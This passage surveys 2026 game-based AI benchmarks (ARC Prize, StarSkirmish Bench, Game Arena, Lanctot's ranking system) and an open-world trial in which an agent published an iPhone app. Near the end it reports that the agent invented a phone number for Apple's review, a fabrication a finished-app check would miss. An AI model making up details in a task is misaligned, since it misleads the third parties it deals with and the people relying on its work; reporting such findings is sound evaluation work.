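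The simplest kind of memorising can't explain GPT-6 Astra's result, because the games were not public. Critics had said that game-playing agents lacked this kind of skill at games they were playing for the first time. Working out how much of the skill comes from practice on similar games would take a full account of the model's training. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but adds that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

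Other games are still hard for the same models. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), models get one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs, but they won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people. The hour is a tight limit, and the task tests programming as much as strategy. Even so, a near-perfect score on one set of games doesn't guarantee success at another.

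Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, instead have models play each other in Game Arena, which began with chess in 2025. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf, a game in which players talk to work out who is lying. Stronger opponents make the test harder, so models can't outgrow it as they outgrew ARC-AGI-3. Kelly argues that Werewolf tests the communication and negotiation that an assistant needs at work. That is plausible, but the announcement doesn't compare Werewolf ratings with job performance.

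Lanctot (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, treats the choice of games as a design decision, which addresses the complaint that researchers pick whatever games are at hand. The system rates each of its ten games on the skills needed to play it, so that gaps in the collection are visible, and gives every game equal weight in the overall ranking. It also runs more matches between models whose order is still uncertain, which reduced the number of matches by about 62%. Establishing whether a model that plans well in these games also plans well in other settings requires evidence from those settings.

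Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, looked for such evidence by giving an agent the real task of building a simple iPhone app and publishing it in Apple's App Store, including handling the forms, the privacy policy and Apple's review. The agent succeeded after one avoidable intervention by a person, when it could not find some login details it had stored. It also invented a phone number for the review process, which a test that checked only the finished app would have missed.

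The whole trial cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on checking whether Apple had finished its review. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a single trial can't rank models or show how often an agent would succeed, and they want such trials to supplement benchmarks. To rank models, researchers still need a task they can repeat many times under the same conditions, and games provide that cheaply.
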